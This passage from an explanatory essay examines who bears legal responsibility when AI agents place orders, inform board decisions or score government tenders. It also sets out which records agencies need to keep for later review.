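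*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. It concerns a consumer who relied on a wrong answer, but its reasoning extends easily to purchasing. If a hospital's software agent tells a supplier that the hospital will pay within ten days, the supplier has no way of knowing that nobody approved the promise.

Contract law already covers programs that buy and sell. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The rule was written for much simpler software, but it doesn't depend on how the program works.

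Suppose a hospital wants 6,000 boxes of gloves at €3.10 each, but its AI agent orders 60,000, which costs €186,000 instead of €18,600. Under rules like these, the hospital will probably owe the full price unless it can show that the seller knew, or should have known, about the mistake. The hospital has a good argument if a clerk at the factory noticed that the order was ten times the usual size and shipped it anyway, but if the seller also uses software, there may have been no clerk to notice.

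Singapore's highest court considered this question in 2020, in *Quoine v. B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Because the programs had agreed on the prices without any person knowing, the majority asked what the firm's programmer had known when he wrote the software. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those prices. That test better protects a firm whose software makes an absurd mistake. The majority's test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody programmed the particular offer it made.

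The hospital may try to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. Software contracts often cap what the vendor must pay, commonly at one year's fees. With that cap, if the hospital pays €40,000 a year and can't return or resell the 54,000 extra boxes, which cost €167,400, it must bear at least €127,400 itself. The vendor also loses little from its worst mistakes, so a spending limit in the hospital's own systems protects it better than the contract does.

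### Directors who rely on software

Courts seldom hold directors liable merely because a decision turned out badly. They look at how the directors reached it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors who act in good faith may rely on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and advisers. They may rely on an outside adviser only if they reasonably believe the adviser is competent in the matter and if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care.

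An AI system is not a person, so a board that takes a forecast straight from a chatbot has a weak claim to this protection. The claim is stronger if an officer tested the system, presents the forecast as part of her own report and can answer questions about it. A useful side effect of the rule is that it gives boards a reason to have a named person review the software's output before they rely on it.

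The directors still have to think for themselves, even with that person involved. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute presentation and had not studied how the price was set. In 2011 an Australian court found that the directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that misclassified more than a billion dollars of short-term debt. They had relied on managers and auditors, but the judge held that they should have read the accounts and noticed the error. A director who approves an acquisition because the software rated it highly would be in a similar position if its summary contained a mistake she could have spotted.

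### What an agency is allowed to inspect

An agency can't explain a decision if its supplier won't explain the software behind it. Houston's school district had this problem when it used a private company's statistical model to score its teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go to trial on the grounds that they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the district later settled.

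An agency usually reaches a language model over the internet, and the vendor may update or retire the model at any time. An inspector who wants to rerun a tender with the bidder's nationality changed may find that the version that scored it no longer exists. The contract can also forbid the agency from publishing test results or passing logs to a third party.

The agency has the most power to change such terms before it signs, but it has to know what to ask for. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Defense Department's strategies for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems as conflicted. The department may drive suppliers away if it demands every right, but with few rights it may be unable to inspect or replace what it has bought. GAO's 2026 report on how federal agencies acquire AI urges them to collect and share lessons from earlier purchases,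 which would help offices buying such software for the first time.

The other limit is expertise, because an agency may have the right to see a model's test results but employ nobody who can tell whether the tests were any good. If it hires a consultant, the consultant may also work for the vendor. Agencies could share a small team of specialists, since few need a full-time expert in bid-scoring software but all will occasionally need one for a week.

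Agencies probably don't need vendors' most closely guarded information. A July 2025 executive order on language models tells federal agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. An inspector could learn little about one contract award from those numbers, and would benefit more from the right to rerun the tender on the original version of the model.

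With a standard clause, such as the federal contract clause on AI of October 2026, each agency doesn't have to negotiate these points alone. Such a clause helps a losing bidder only if it covers the logs of individual evaluations as well as general information about the model. It must also require the vendor to keep the version used, or a working substitute, available until the time for legal challenges has passed, and allow the agency to give the material to a court and to the other side's experts.

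### The records an outsider would need

The documents that survived in the known cases usually answered only some questions. Someone who was not involved would need the following to reconstruct a decision.

| Record | Question it answers | Case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the software, on what test results and legal advice | Who is answerable for using it? | Robodebt, where officials hid the legal weakness |
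| Exact instructions, settings and software version | What was the software asked to do? | The humanities grants, where plaintiffs obtained the question put to ChatGPT |
| Documents the software received | Did it see enough to judge? | The VA, where it saw only the first 10,000 characters |
| Every output, including rejected ones, with times and recipients | Could it have influenced the decision? | TRAX, where the government's account changed |
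| Each reviewer's own opinion before seeing the output, and time spent | Did a person judge separately? | Cigna, where the average was 1.2 seconds |
| Changes to the output, with reasons | What did the person add? | TRAX, where one evaluation closely matched the AI report |
| The final decision, linked to each recommendation | How often did people follow the software? | The VA, which has not published such a list |

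Some of these are far cheaper than others. Software can save instructions, inputs, outputs and times automatically, but separate opinions take up staff time. If three evaluators each need two extra days at €400 a day, the cost is €2,400. That is small for a contract like the one at White Sands but too much for a €400 order. For small orders, a hospital can keep the automatic log and collect separate opinions only on a random sample.

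Officials may fear that a fuller record gives their opponents more to attack. The TRAX ruling adds to that fear, because the reports hurt the government only once they were in the file. The National Law Review points out that the ruling doesn't require agencies to preserve every AI analysis they produce. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the Army should delete such reports quickly or keep them away from the board.

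Agencies that keep few records also take a risk. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in which the same court blocked an order by the Army's Aviation and Missile Command because the technical evaluation did not explain enough for a judge to review it. AI was not the issue in that case, but an evaluator who pastes in a program's conclusion may struggle to explain it later. Agencies would have less reason to weigh the risk of keeping records against the risk of not keeping them if a rule set out what they must keep and judges presumed that any missing record was unfavourable to the agency.

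Confidentiality need not stop a court from examining prompts and logs, because the court could handle them as GAO handled confidential material in TRAX's protest. Bids contain prices and business plans that competitors should not see, but the protest went ahead under a protective order, which lets approved lawyers read confidential material without showing it to their clients. GAO later published a redacted decision.

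A purchasing body can check whether its records are good enough before a lawsuit arises. Once a year, it could give the complete file on a finished purchase to an auditor who took no part in it and ask her who chose the winner, which findings came from software and what would have changed the result. If she has to call the evaluators to find out, the file is incomplete. This matters because some of the evaluators will have left in a few years.
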